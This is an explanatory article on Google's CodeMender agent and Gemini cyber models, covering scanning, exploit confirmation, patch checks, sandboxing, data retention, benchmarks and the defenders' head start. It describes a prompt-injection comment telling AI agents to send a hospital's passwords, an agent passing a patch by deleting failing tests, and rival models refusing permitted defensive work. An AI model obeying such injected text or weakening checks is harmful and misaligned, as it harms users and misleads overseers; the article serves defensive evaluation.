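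In a full scan, an agent might notice the copying, trace the name back to the incoming message and see that nothing along the way limits its length. It then reports a finding with the flaw's location, type and severity. Since 5 October, CodeMender has needed a concrete, workable attack before it reports a finding with high confidence, but the finding is still only a suspicion at this stage because nobody has tried the attack.

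A scan can also miss a flaw because CodeMender doesn't read the file that contains it. CodeMender reads only files with certain name endings, such as ".c" for C. The default list covers the major programming languages but leaves out most shell scripts (short programs that run other programs) and settings files in common formats such as XML and YAML. Google Cloud's *Install and configure the CLI*, the setup guide for the client, says that modern applications often have vulnerabilities in such files and explains how to include those files.

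CodeMender also skips folders called "vendor" and "node_modules", where programmers keep copies of other people's libraries, because large folders make scans slow and expensive. If the importer's faulty copying code were in one of these folders, the default scan would miss it. The default list of languages covers those Google Cloud has tested most. CodeMender can read others if the customer adds them, but results will vary, and Google Cloud does not publish formal evaluations for individual languages.

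### Why several cheap calls can beat an expensive one

CodeMender makes several cheap calls because one call cannot cover all the paths through a program. If the importer makes 20 yes-or-no decisions while it handles a message, such as whether a result is a correction or whether the patient has a second surname, there can be 2²⁰ paths, or about a million. In a single call, the model follows only the paths that look promising, and a second call may follow different ones.

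A hypothetical example shows how much this can help. Suppose a call to a cheap model has a 30 percent chance of finding the overflow, and a call to a model that costs five times as much has a 60 percent chance. If the cheap calls are independent, five of them cost the same as one expensive call and have about an 83 percent chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of finding the overflow at least once.

In practice the calls are not independent, because the same model tends to miss the same flaws each time. Popa and Flynn note that basic models can get stuck in a loop, finding one issue repeatedly while missing critical ones. If all five calls make the same mistake, the chance of finding the flaw stays at 30 percent. Repetition also helps little with a flaw that the cheap model rarely finds. At 1 percent per call, five calls reach only about 5 percent, and the hospital would probably do better to pay for the larger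 model. CodeMender lets users pick a model for each command.

Splitting the scan by file reduces the overlap because each part starts from different code. CodeMender merges the agents' results by giving each finding a fingerprint, so a flaw found by three agents can appear only once.

When CodeMender merges findings, it can combine too few, so that the hospital's programmers read about the same overflow three times, or too many, so that they may miss a second flaw. Google has had to correct both problems. On 30 September it fixed duplicates that arose when agents wrote the same file path or type of flaw in different ways. On 5 October it stopped CodeMender from merging different types of flaw on the same line, and a week later it corrected more findings that CodeMender had wrongly combined.

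A report with no findings can also be misleading. Until a correction on 10 November, CodeMender could report zero findings for a folder it did not have permission to read. Until 19 November, a scan of recent changes could signal success even when parts of it had failed, so a pipeline set to block unsafe code would have let the change through.

### Confirming that it is real

In the second stage, the security team gives CodeMender the finding's identification number and asks it to verify the flaw. An agent works out how to build the importer and writes an exploit, in this case a message with a 300-character name. The client builds the program and sends it the message in the sandbox. (If the chosen model blocks the request, CodeMender may retry with another, as described above.)

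If the importer crashes where the agent predicted, the team has good evidence that the memory error is real. The team does not yet know whether an attacker could use the error to run commands, which takes more work than causing a crash. But a crash alone could stop test results from reaching the wards, so the hospital has enough reason to fix the error.

A failed exploit is harder to interpret. The flaw may be harmless, the agent may have built the importer with different settings from the live version, or it may not have found the right message. CodeMender can dismiss a finding that it judges impossible to exploit. Users can set a time limit, and if CodeMender reaches it before confirming the flaw, the finding stays open, according to Google Cloud's *scan and verify*. There is no time limit by default, but since 5 November CodeMender has limited the number of exploratory steps an agent can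 take, because some sessions kept running commands without end.

After the agent finishes, CodeMender normally runs the exploit script again to check the agent's report. Users can turn off this second run for high-confidence findings, but the agent must still write and run an exploit.

The most common cause of failure is a build that needs the internet. Many programs download libraries during the build, but the sandbox blocks outgoing connections by default. If the importer has to download a library for reading laboratory messages, the build fails and CodeMender has no program to attack.

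The hospital can solve this by downloading the library beforehand, which keeps the sandbox closed. It can also open the sandbox to the internet, but CodeMender cannot yet limit the connection to specific sites. Or it can turn the sandbox off for that run, which is the riskiest choice when the next step is to run an exploit.

### Repairing it

Once CodeMender has confirmed the overflow, the team can ask for a patch. Google Cloud's *Fix code vulnerabilities and manage diffs* describes four steps:

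1. The agents in the cloud write a candidate patch.
2. The client applies it to a copy of the code in the sandbox.
3. The client runs the customer's build command, which compiles the program and runs its ordinary tests.
4. The client runs the exploit again to confirm that it no longer works.

If everything passes, CodeMender applies the patch to the team's working copy of the code. The result is a diff, a list of the lines the patch adds and removes. The team can inspect it, edit it or undo all the changes from that session.

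Google described these checks in August, but CodeMender does not seem to have enforced the third one consistently at first. The 24 September release notes list a correction that requires the build and tests to succeed before CodeMender marks a flaw as fixed. Customers who used it before then may want to check that the patches for their "fixed" flaws compile.

A second model also judges the patch. Google product managers Gerstenhaber and Viernickel (2026) say in *Now in preview*, their announcement of CodeMender's preview, that this "LLM-as-a-judge" makes sure the patch does not disrupt what the software already does. The four-step description does not mention the judge, so it is unclear when it checks the patch or what happens if it finds a problem.

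Google goes further on its product page, saying that CodeMender tests the changed code to ensure "program equivalence", meaning that everything except the flaw works as before. Tests cannot guarantee this, because they try only some of the possible inputs. The judge can consider untested inputs, but it can be wrong, and it may overlook the same things as the model that wrote the patch if both come from the same family.

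The customer's own tests are therefore important. Suppose the patch cuts every name off after 63 characters. The exploit fails, the importer compiles, and the tests pass because they use short names like "Anna Berg". When a result arrives for a patient with a longer name, the importer cuts the name short, cannot match it to a record, and leaves the result in a queue that nobody reads. A better patch would make room for long names, or reject an overlong message and alert someone.

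A careful judge or a programmer reading the diff might catch the mistake, but the build command can catch it only if somebody has written a test with a long name. If the hospital has no tests and its command only compiles the program, the third step shows only that the patch is valid C.

The exploit is also limited, because it shows only that one attack no longer works. The importer may copy the patient's address in the same unsafe way. Google says CodeMender repairs the underlying cause, not just the case in the exploit, but a reviewer should still check the neighboring lines.

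An agent could also get a patch through by weakening the checks, for example by removing a failing test from the build. Since 5 October, CodeMender has prevented its agents from changing build definitions, pipeline settings or the configuration of other code-checking tools unless these relate to the flaw. This rule does not obviously cover test files, so reviewers should be suspicious of a patch that edits them.

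TechRepublic pointed out in July that Google had not published false-positive rates, the share of patches customers accept, or how often a patch breaks something else. Without these numbers, a customer cannot estimate how many mistakes the checks will miss and people will have to catch.

### What a person has to approve

By default, CodeMender asks for permission before it runs a command or writes to a file. When it is only looking for flaws, in a sandbox with no network access, it runs commands without asking, because there it cannot change the code or send anything out.

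Google introduced the sandbox on 4 August 2026, two weeks after the preview began, and left it off by default so that builds could download what they needed. According to Google Cloud's setup guide as of 11 August, the sandbox was still off by default, and commands ran directly on the user's computer without isolation when it was off. Google turned it on by default on 12 August, according to Google Cloud's release notes. It was still on by default in late November.

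| Default setting | 11 August 2026 | Late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Off | On |
| Internet access inside the sandbox | Blocked | Blocked |
| Permission before running a command | Required | Required, except when finding flaws in the closed sandbox |
| Permission before changing a file | Required | Required |

The sandbox uses the operating system's features to limit what a command can reach. It hides the folders where programmers usually keep passwords and keys, and removes secrets from the settings it passes to each command. Google recommends it for everyday work but warns that it protects less well than a virtual machine, which simulates a complete computer. The sandbox is still experimental on Windows. Under Google's terms, customers who run CodeMender without any sandbox do so at their own risk.

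These limits also matter because the code may be hostile. A file that the hospital downloaded from a stranger could contain a comment with instructions for AI agents to send the hospital's passwords to a certain address, a trick known as prompt injection. A filter in CodeMender stops the session when it detects this. A project's settings file can tighten CodeMender's security settings but cannot turn off the sandbox or the prompts, so a stranger's code cannot use that file to disable these protections.

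The user can turn the prompts off, however. One option approves every command and file change for a single run, and other settings do so permanently. Pipelines need advance approval because nobody is there to answer the prompts. Without it, CodeMender does not run the command or write the file.

Google says that a developer always reviews and approves a patch before it becomes part of the official code. CodeMender's default settings support this, but the customer has to make sure the review happens. A hospital, for example, could write a pipeline that automatically approves every change and commits it to the official code without anyone seeing the patch. Even with approval prompts on, someone who has to approve forty commands in an afternoon may stop reading them.

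### What leaves the customer's machine

The client sends the agents pieces of code and sometimes whole files, along with details of suspected flaws, proposed patches and command output. It does not upload the full codebase, but a thorough scan goes through the code file by file, so the pieces could add up to a large part of it. Google says it does not use customers' code to train its models. The commands run in the customer's environment, but the agents' reasoning happens outside it, even though Google's product page says that scanning and fixing happen "entirely within your configured environment".

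The client separately sends usage data that identifies the account and the project. It includes the number of lines CodeMender scanned, the number of findings at each severity level, whether the sandbox was on, and whether the user had skipped the prompts. The data contains no code or descriptions of the flaws, but Google could still learn, for example, that a particular hospital has eleven critical findings, which the hospital might want to keep private. Customers can turn this reporting off.

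Google says that none of its engineers can read customers' data in the live system, and it separates the data by organization and billing project. But it may monitor participants' use of cyber models more closely than CodeMender's general privacy promises suggest, since it places its newest cyber model under a special section of its terms and refers customers to a page on abuse monitoring.

In July, Gerstenhaber and Viernickel promised "zero retention of source code data". Taken literally, this contradicts the seven-day limit on keeping session data mentioned above, because session data includes pieces of code. Google keeps this data so that users can resume an interrupted scan.

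The product page offers a way to reconcile them. It says that Google keeps no source code, prompts, scan results or patches "beyond active session data", which it encrypts and stores for up to seven days from the start of the session. "Zero retention" would then mean that Google keeps nothing after the session data is deleted. This reading is reasonable, but most customers wouldn't guess it from the July announcement. A scan that the hospital started on Monday and abandoned on Tuesday could leave parts of the importer's code on Google's servers until the following Monday. To delete the data sooner, the hospital would have to send a specific request.

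The results, including working exploits for unfixed flaws, end up on the customer's machine. An attacker who gets into that machine could skip much of the work of finding flaws and writing exploits for them.

### What a session costs

Google Cloud's documentation shows a sample session that used 40,000 tokens of input and 12,000 of output, with a total of 60,000. The total is higher than the sum because it may include tokens from the model's internal reasoning. At the introductory price of ordinary Gemini 3.8 Flash, $0.75 per million input tokens and $3.75 per million output tokens, the session costs:

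- Input: 40,000 × $0.75 / 1,000,000 = $0.03
- Output: 12,000 × $3.75 / 1,000,000 = $0.045
- Total: $0.075, or 7.5 cents

If Google bills the remaining 8,000 tokens as output, the total rises by 3 cents to 10.5 cents. This estimate is not based on the price of Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, which may be higher.

The sample illustrates the display, not the typical cost of a scan. It took 14 steps and less than four minutes, while a full scan involves many sessions. If the hospital had 2,000 files and each used as many tokens as the sample, one scan would cost between $150 and $210. That is cheap compared with a human security review, but scanning every file every night would become expensive. Scanning only the changed files would cost much less.

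A larger model, such as Gemini 4 Argon, costs more. The programmer Simon Willison reported on his weblog that Argon's price would double on 1 December, to $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. At those rates the sample session costs 40 cents, or 56 cents with the extra tokens, more than five times as much as with 3.8 Flash. Both estimates may be somewhat high, because Google charges less for input that a model has recently processed, and agents reread much of their input.

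Customers who made a budget early on may instead have set it too low. Until 5 October, CodeMender displayed only the tokens from the last step of a session, although Google billed for all of them.

### The link with Wiz, and a product still in preview

CodeMender can find a flaw in the hospital's importer, but it can't necessarily determine how urgent the flaw is. The flaw needs fixing right away if the importer is open to the internet, but can wait until next week if the importer runs on an isolated machine. Wiz's software maps a customer's cloud systems and the connections between them, so it can show whether the importer is exposed.

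Google combines CodeMender and Wiz with Gemini and Mandiant's incident response experts in a product called AI Threat Defense. A Wiz agent called Green tells CodeMender which flaws to patch and gives it information about where the software runs. Another, called Red, attacks the running application to find out whether a flaw can be exploited there. Google also plans to have Wiz start CodeMender's scans. It described this feature as "coming soon" in July, and its product page still does.

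CodeMender is still in preview. Google's release notes announced it twice on 21 July, once as a public preview and once as a public preview "for select customers", which probably explains why news reports disagreed about how open it was. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google puts new limits on AI agents that hunt threats*, reported on 5 November that it remained in preview, and Google still used that label on 23 November when it added a new model. Google had promised models from other companies by the end of the year, but in mid-November the documentation listed only Gemini models.

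The cyber models are further along in release than the agent. On 16 September, Google made Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, which it described as a version with additional cybersecurity training, generally available to approved customers. On 23 November, it added Gemini 4 Neon for cyber. Approved customers can call this model directly from their own software, without CodeMender or its sandbox, prompts and checks.

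## What the tests and Google's own use show

Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, the model Google launched Fairwind with, scores about as well as much larger models on the tests Google has published. But in the one outside repair test Google cites for it, the model correctly repaired fewer than half the flaws. Newer Gemini models score around 70 percent on later versions of that test. Most of the remaining evidence comes from Google or from Wiz, which Google owns.

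### Finding flaws

Google's most prominent result is on CyberGym, a public test that uses old flaws in open-source software. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said 3.8 Flash Cyber scored 86.2 percent, according to the technology site i-SCOOP. Google gives no figure in the text of its launch post and says only that the model beat its predecessor and significantly larger models.

Google calls CyberGym the standard benchmark for finding vulnerabilities, but agents start with a description of each flaw. They also receive the unrepaired code, and have to write an input that triggers the flaw. The benchmark contains 1,507 flaws from 188 software projects. With the hospital's importer, the agent would know from the start that a long name overruns the memory, and would only have to build a message that crashes the program. This is closer to CodeMender's second stage, confirming a flaw, than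 to its first.

CyberGym's flaws are also public, so a model may have been trained on them. They all come from OSS-Fuzz, which Google uses for training. Google may have excluded them, but it doesn't say so in the text of either launch post.

The comparison with rivals is also inexact. CodeMender could call the July model up to five times before giving the one answer that counted, while the rival models' scores came from their makers, who may have used different rules. Outsiders can run the test using Inspect Evals' *CyberGym*, the version in the British government's library of AI tests, but they would need Google's approval to try one of its cyber models on it.

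CyberGym covers only code in C and C++, so Google built an internal test in which the model has to find flaws itself in complex codebases written in 20 programming languages. 3.8 Flash Cyber succeeded more than 70 percent of the time, which Google describes as a big leap over its earlier models. This test is closer to what a hospital needs, since a hospital's booking site is probably not written in C. But Google has not published the number of tasks, the rule for success or any rival's score, so nobody outside Google can tell whether 70 percent is a good result.

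The most informative discovery test is an older one that Popa and Flynn reported in July. It gave three models the same number of calls to find issues in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the programs inside web pages. Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber found 55 different confirmed issues, ordinary 3.5 Flash found 47, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 36. Flash Cyber's 55 included 10 that neither of the other models found.

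The lead over ordinary Flash is only eight issues, and a second run might have produced a different gap. Google scans Chrome's code repeatedly, partly because models return different results each time. Popa and Flynn don't say how many calls each model made, how many false alarms it raised, or how many issues the other models found that Flash Cyber missed. Opus 4.6 was also an old model by July. But a call to Opus 4.6 presumably costs more than one to Flash, so a trial with equal budgets might have widened Flash Cyber's lead over it.

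Popa and Flynn avoided the problem of public flaws by testing on new changes to Chrome, which contained flaws nobody had yet disclosed. 3.5 Flash Cyber again did significantly better than ordinary 3.5 Flash. The comparison excludes the newest rival models because they refused the work. A refusal matters to a defender who needs the job done, but it doesn't show how well the model could have done it.

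### Repairing flaws

The best outside evidence on repair comes from CWE-bench, a test by Collinear AI, which sells evaluations and training data for AI models. (CWE stands for Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalog of the kinds of mistakes programmers make.) *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version, in which the researchers add new flaws to a real open-source project. The agent receives the code and a description of who might attack the system, but no hint about what the mistake is, where it is or how many places it affects. It has an hour and no internet access.

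A repair passes only if it blocks every exploit the testers wrote and the program's existing functions still work. Partial fixes get no credit. In one example from Collinear AI (2026), the software had several ways of canceling a user's login. Three of four leading agents fixed the paths already publicly documented as faulty but missed a new one that Collinear had added.

Google reported in September that 3.8 Flash Cyber had a pass@1 of 47.2 percent, against 47.8 percent for "a leading frontier model" that cost significantly more. Collinear launched the first version of CWE-bench, v0, on the same day with Anthropic's Fable 5 in first place at 47 percent, so Fable 5 is probably the unnamed model. The 0.6-point gap is tiny. If Collinear made four attempts at each of the 100 tasks, as it did later, the gap amounts to about two attempts out of 400.

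Google's later models have much higher scores, but on different versions of the test:

| CWE-bench version | Gemini model | Pass@1 | Best rival in the same comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| v0 (100 tasks) | 3.8 Flash Cyber | 47.2% | 47.8% (unnamed) |
| v1 | 4 Argon | 68.0% | 68.0% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| v1 | 4 Carbon | 71.0% | 68.0% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| v2 (250 tasks) | 4 Argon | 65.0% | 67.1% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
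| v2 (250 tasks) | 4 Neon | 70.7% | 67.1% (Claude Opus 5.5) |

Help Net Security identifies Argon's 68 percent as a v1 score. Google DeepMind's table lists the same 68 percent next to Carbon's 71 percent, so Carbon's score is presumably from v1 too.

The 21-point rise in score between 3.8 Flash Cyber and Argon may come partly from changes to the test. While developing it, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues replaced checks that had rejected valid repairs, which can raise every model's score. No model in the table has a score on both v0 and a later version, so the effect of the test changes can't be separated from any improvement in the models. Comparisons within each version are safer, and in those Google's models are level with the best rivals or a few points ahead or behind. On v2, the statistical ranges of the top four agents, including Argon, overlap.

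The test conditions also differ. Google tested Carbon without guardrails, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing* (2026). Collinear counted every refusal as a failure in its own v2 runs. A participant using Carbon's cyber version can probably expect a result close to Google's. A clinic using an ordinary model might do worse, because the model may refuse some of the work.

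Argon lacks the low cost that was one of Google's main arguments for 3.8 Flash Cyber. In Collinear's v2 runs, an attempt with Argon cost $3.70 on average, twice the $1.85 for Claude Opus 5.5, which scored slightly higher. In Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), another outside test of finding and patching bugs, Argon was third as of 5 November with 77.9 percent, almost level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol at 78.0 percent. Argon cost $5.11 per test, compared with $1.34 for GPT-6 Sol.

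### Exploitation improved more than repair

Google also published Carbon's scores on two other outside tests. SEC-bench Pro tests whether a model can find flaws in real software, and ExploitGym tests whether it can turn flaws into working exploits.

| Test | Carbon | Argon | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-bench Pro (finding) | 88.2% | 83.4% | 85.4% | Not given |
| ExploitGym (exploiting) | 54.8% | 42.0% | 42.4% | 34.5% |
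| CWE-bench (repairing) | 71.0% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 67.0% |

Carbon's biggest gain over Argon was in exploitation, as Cyber Security 360's *Gemini 4 Carbon, Google porta gli agenti AI nella caccia alle falle* (2026) pointed out. Carbon gained 12.8 points there and only three in repair. Points on different tests aren't equivalent, so this comparison is rough. In September, Google said it had prioritized repair over exploitation for 3.8 Flash Cyber. Carbon's gains don't fit that priority well, but Google may have had other priorities for Carbon.

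Defenders need exploits too, but if a model gets better at exploiting vulnerabilities faster than at fixing them, Google has more reason to be careful about who uses it.

### What 47.2 percent means, and what more attempts add

Pass@1 is the average share of attempts that succeed. If 3.8 Flash Cyber made one attempt at each of 100 flaws like those in CWE-bench v0, it would correctly repair about 47. In the other cases, it would overlook the flaw, fix only part of it, or break something else in the program.

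Even the 47 don't predict how well an agent would do for a particular customer. A hospital's software, for example, has its own mix of flaws, and Collinear chose difficult ones. Cyber Security 360 likewise notes that Carbon's 71 percent doesn't mean it could make 71 percent of a company's software safe. Results also vary with the kind of flaw. On v2, the best agent repaired 59.8 percent of flaws in logins and sessions, but 79.5 percent of those in cryptography and the handling of secrets.

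More attempts help with repair for the same reason that repeated calls help with finding flaws. If each of five independent attempts had a 50 percent chance of success, at least one would succeed 96.9 percent of the time (1 − 0.5⁵).

Extra attempts helped Argon much less than its pass@1 of 65.0 percent on v2 would suggest. If its attempts had been independent and every task equally hard, at least one of four would have succeeded on 98.5 percent of the 250 tasks (1 − 0.35⁴), leaving about four unsolved. In fact, at least one succeeded on 77.2 percent, leaving 57 unsolved.

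Much of the gap exists because tasks differ greatly in difficulty. An agent that always repairs half of the flaws and never repairs the other half also has a pass@1 of 50 percent, but more attempts would not improve its results. GPT-6 Astra comes fairly close to this pattern. It passed all four attempts on 138 tasks, failed all four on 68, and had mixed results on only 44.

Trying a different model can help more than trying the same one again. Claude Opus 5.5, the best single agent, repaired 198 of the 250 flaws at least once in four attempts. Together, Claude Opus 5.5, Muse Wonder and Argon repaired 226. CodeMender users can't easily combine models this way while they can choose only among Gemini models.

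If four attempts produce four patches for the importer and only one is correct, the hospital also has to work out which one. Collinear can identify it with hidden exploits and tests, which it wrote knowing exactly where the flaws were. The hospital has only CodeMender's exploit, its own tests and a programmer's judgment, so it may pick a patch that would have failed Collinear's checks.

The case for cheap models is strong, though, when the checks are good. On CWE-bench v2, four attempts with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese model, cost about 16 cents in total and produced at least one correct repair on 73.6 percent of tasks, while one attempt with Argon cost $3.70 and succeeded on 65.0 percent. Google made much the same argument for its own Flash models.

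### The Chrome figures

Google's Chrome security team found that 3.8 Flash Cyber produced 2.6 times as many correct patches for flaws in Chrome as the best commercial models, which were much larger. The result is impressive but hard to assess, because Google doesn't name the other models, explain who judged the patches, or give the number of correct patches. The ratio could mean 13 correct patches against 5, or 260 against 100.

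If every model worked on the same flaws, a rival can have repaired at most 38 percent of them, because 2.6 times any higher share would exceed 100 percent. Yet on CWE-bench, the unnamed rival was slightly ahead of Google's model.

Refusals could explain much of the difference. If two equally skilled models each repair half of the flaws they work on, but one refuses 60 of 100 tasks, that model produces 20 correct patches and the other produces 50, or 2.5 times as many. Google doesn't say whether any models refused tasks in September, only that newer rivals had refused similar work on Chrome by July. Google's models may also have an advantage on Chrome because they trained on Chromium or because the Chrome team's harness suits them better.

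The Chrome team made a larger claim for Carbon, saying it was more than 10 times better at producing high-quality fixes than another lab's large model. If that is also a ratio of successes on the same flaws, the other model repaired fewer than 10 percent of them. Diario TI noted that Google hadn't published a method for its patching figures or identified the rival. A gap that large is very hard to reconcile with Carbon's three-point lead on CWE-bench, and refusals seem an even more likely explanation here.

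Chrome, which billions of people use, provides more concrete evidence. Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in versions 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined, according to Chrome Unboxed, a news site about Google products. One AI agent writes several possible patches, another criticizes them, and others write and run tests before a human developer looks at the result. The whole process, including the human developers' work, produced that total, so it can't be credited to a Fairwind model.

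### What Wiz measured

Wiz reported that on its internal penetration testing benchmark, 3.8 Flash Cyber had 7.5 to 9.7 percent higher recall than other leading models, at a cost 2.3 to 5.2 times lower. Recall is the share of real flaws that a model finds. Google doesn't specify whether the recall gains are relative or in percentage points. If a rival finds 60 of 100 flaws, a 7.5 percent relative gain would mean finding 64 or 65, while a gain of 7.5 percentage points would mean finding 67 or 68.

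High recall is easy to achieve if false alarms don't count, since a model that flagged every line of code would find every flaw. In the *Security Benchmark* from Appen, a company that sells AI training data, none of the top five models by recall was in the top five on a score that also penalizes false alarms. One model produced as many as 474 false alarms. Google gave no false-alarm rate with Wiz's recall figures.

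The harness can also produce a difference of this size. In Wiz's *Cyber Model Arena*, a separate public ranking of older models, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 42.9 percent on flaws in code when it ran in Google's harness and 35.2 percent in Anthropic's. To Wiz's credit, the ranking put a Claude model narrowly ahead of Google's best.

Wiz later reported that Carbon led its tests of web penetration, again without public counts.

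### Flaws found in real systems

In September, Google's Cloud Vulnerability Research team used 3.8 Flash Cyber to find what Google calls a critical foundational vulnerability in less than two hours. Google says such a discovery usually takes months. The two hours presumably don't include the team's earlier work choosing where to look or any later repair. Google lists the find under securing its own code, so it could probably fix the flaw itself, but it doesn't say whether it has. Popa and Flynn also don't say whether Google repaired the flaws the same team found with the July model.

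Google also says that Argon found a critical vulnerability in healthcare software that hospitals use worldwide. The flaw exposed sensitive personal information, and earlier frontier models had missed it. Argon was working through Scan for Good, a free Wiz service that looks for serious exposures in critical public infrastructure and fixes them.

Help Net Security noted when the news came out that Google didn't say whether anyone had patched the flaw. *Google says new Gemini model found critical flaw in hospital software* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Google didn't name the vendor either. Withholding the name may be sensible, because it would show attackers where to look while hospitals were still exposed. But a hospital reading the announcement can't tell whether it uses the software, and outsiders can't check how serious the flaw was or why other models missed it.

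These cases show that the models can find serious flaws in working systems, but not how often they do, because Google has not published how many hours the models searched without finding anything.

### Whether a patch that passes is correct

A patch can pass a test and still be wrong. *PatchBench* (2026) ran OpenAI's coding agent Codex, with the model GPT-5.6 Sol, on SEC-bench, an older repair test that is separate from SEC-bench Pro. The agent passed 97.3 percent of the 300 tasks, which come from public flaws in C and C++ programs, with a spending limit of $5 per task.

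The researchers doubted that this meant the model could reliably repair flaws. The flaws were public, so the model might have memorized the programmers' original patches. Each task also checked the patch against only one exploit, so a patch could pass even if it only hid that crash or broke a normal function. CodeMender's check has the same weakness because it reruns the same exploit.

CodeMender's AI judge may not make up for it. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Patrick Deininger and Wolfgang Slany, who found that AI judges can agree with one another about a patch and still be wrong about what happens when the program runs. Collinear therefore used AI judges only to improve its tests and based the score on the tests alone. It also made sure that the original public patch would fail, so a model can't pass by reproducing it from memory. These precautions make a score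 of 65 or 70 percent on CWE-bench more credible than 97 percent on SEC-bench.

Cost comparisons also need care. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of 13 benchmarks and datasets, found that none monitors hidden calls to additional models. Unless testers measure the total cost, as Collinear does, an agent that makes five calls could look as cheap as one that makes a single call.

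Participants could supply better evidence from their own code, where nobody planted the flaws, by publishing counts of patches accepted, rejected and later withdrawn. None seems to have done so by early December 2026. Google's launch post has a section for participants' statements, but selected customer comments can't replace those counts. TechRepublic pointed out in July that there was no independent testing in production.

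## How long the head start lasts and whether it is enough

Google gave Fairwind participants a 13-day head start on Gemini 4 Argon and up to 13 days on Gemini 4 Carbon. They got no head start on Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Google released the ordinary Gemini 4 Neon to the public five days before participants received the cyber version.

| Model | First access for participants | General release of the ordinary version | Head start |
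|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September (Cyber version) | 2 September | None |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | 13 October | 13 days |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October | 10 November | Up to 13 days |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 23 November (cyber version) | 18 November | Minus 5 days |

In late November, Google still offered the cyber versions of all four models only to approved users.

Newsbricks' *Google Launches Gemini 4Carbon With Advanced AI Capabilities* (2026) dates Carbon's release to 10 November, which is consistent with the Tuesday release reported in International Business Times' *Google Launches Gemini 4 Carbon, Its 'Strongest Model' Yet, With Swarm Tool*. Pichai wrote on 28 October that "some" defenders would get access that week and more partners later (The Indian Express, *What is Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's new AI model*), so many participants had less than 13 days before the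 release. A hospital that received Carbon on 5 November, for example, would have had five days.

At general release, Carbon became available to paying developers and businesses, and to subscribers of Google AI Ultra. Ultra starts at $100 a month in the US, which is low enough for a thief to afford.

Google does not always give defenders a new model first, and it skipped the head start for Neon. Mediasat's *Google launches Gemini 4 Neon for coding and science tasks* (2026) reports that Neon's cyber version scored 90.5 percent on SEC-bench Pro, the test of finding flaws, slightly more than Carbon, so weakness at security was probably not the reason. Google may have thought the safeguards were ready, since Neon keeps Carbon's level of protection against severe misuse, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*.

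### What happens before general release

Participants use the head start to search their code and fix the flaws they find. Carbon quickly helped its first users find zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that have no patch yet, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is now widely available around the world*. Newsbricks reports that early testing with partners led to patches for critical vulnerabilities. Neither article gives a number.

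Google's Cloud Vulnerability Research team used Carbon to show that two bugs in open-source software were exploitable. International Business Times reports that this led to the bugs being rated critical and, after responsible disclosure, patched. The patches existed by Carbon's general release, but the team may have had the model well before 28 October. Google's own staff can start earlier than any participant. Riley (2026) reports in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* that thousands of Google employees were already using Argon when it went to the first outside defenders.

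Google also adjusts its safeguards during the head start. According to Help Net Security, red teams inside and outside the company tested Argon's protections, and Google was still changing them in response to early testers when it announced the model. Defenders who use the permissive version can't report many wrongly blocked requests, because Google removed its cyber guardrails. But Google could learn from what they manage to do with it which requests it most needs to block for everyone else.

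How long the head start lasts seems to depend on the safeguards. According to Diario TI, Google said it would open Carbon to developers as soon as possible, after collecting feedback and adjusting the safeguards. Google did not mention waiting until participants had repaired a certain number of flaws.

Google gave no date for releasing the model widely. On 28 October, a hospital's security team could not know whether it had two weeks or two months, which made it hard to decide which repairs to start. Google also has a commercial reason to keep the head start short, since it can't sell the model widely until the head start ends, and its competitors are already selling theirs.

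The US government runs a voluntary process that gives it access to models before release, and Google took part with both Argon and Carbon. Mediasat's *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, its most powerful AI model* (2026) describes the process as a program for testing new models. The reports on the two launches do not name the testing agency or say what it tested, how long the testing took or what it found. They also do not say whether Google would delay a release because of a bad result.

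The term "pre-release" is ambiguous. Diario TI says Carbon was tested beforehand. On the day Google gave Argon to the first participants, it said it was taking part in the testing process for that model. The government may therefore have been testing Argon while outside organizations were already using it. If so, "pre-release" would mean before general release.

Pichai also signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump before Argon's launch. Infobae's *ABC de todo lo que puede hacer Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) says the agreement encourages companies to set up audits and internal controls in areas such as cybersecurity and biological threats. The article does not link the agreement to the government's tests, so the agreement isn't evidence of what those tests cover.

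### Thirteen days against 20 to 70

Clemens Viernickel, a product director at Google Cloud, estimated that a patch takes 20 to 70 days to develop, test and approve. According to Constellation Research, he gave the estimate on a call with analysts while presenting CodeMender, a product meant to shorten that time. Constellation Research doesn't mention a study supporting the figures, so they are best treated as a rough guide.

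If the hospital found the flaw in its importer on 30 September, the first day of Argon's head start, it would approve a patch between 20 October and 9 December, based on Viernickel's figures. Ordinary Argon went on general release on 13 October, so an attacker with the same model would have 7 to 57 days to find the flaw before the hospital had even approved the patch.

CodeMender should make participants faster than this. Viernickel did not say how the time divides between development, testing and approval. If approval takes half of it and CodeMender reduces the rest to almost nothing, the process would still take 10 to 35 days. A hospital that needs 10 days could then finish within the head start if it found the flaw in the first three days, but one that needs 35 would be at least 22 days late.

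After a patch is approved, somebody still has to install it on the live system. If the hospital bought the importer from another company, that company has to publish the patch first, and then each of its customers has to install it. Attackers can compare the old and new versions and may be able to work out the flaw from what changed. A hospital that waits a month to install the patch could be in more danger during that month than it was before the patch was published.

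Once the hospital knows about the flaw, it could reject messages with very long names before they reach the importer, or accept messages only from laboratories it knows, while it waits for a patch. Either measure might take an afternoon. Thirteen days could therefore be enough to make many flaws harder to exploit, even if it is not enough to repair them.

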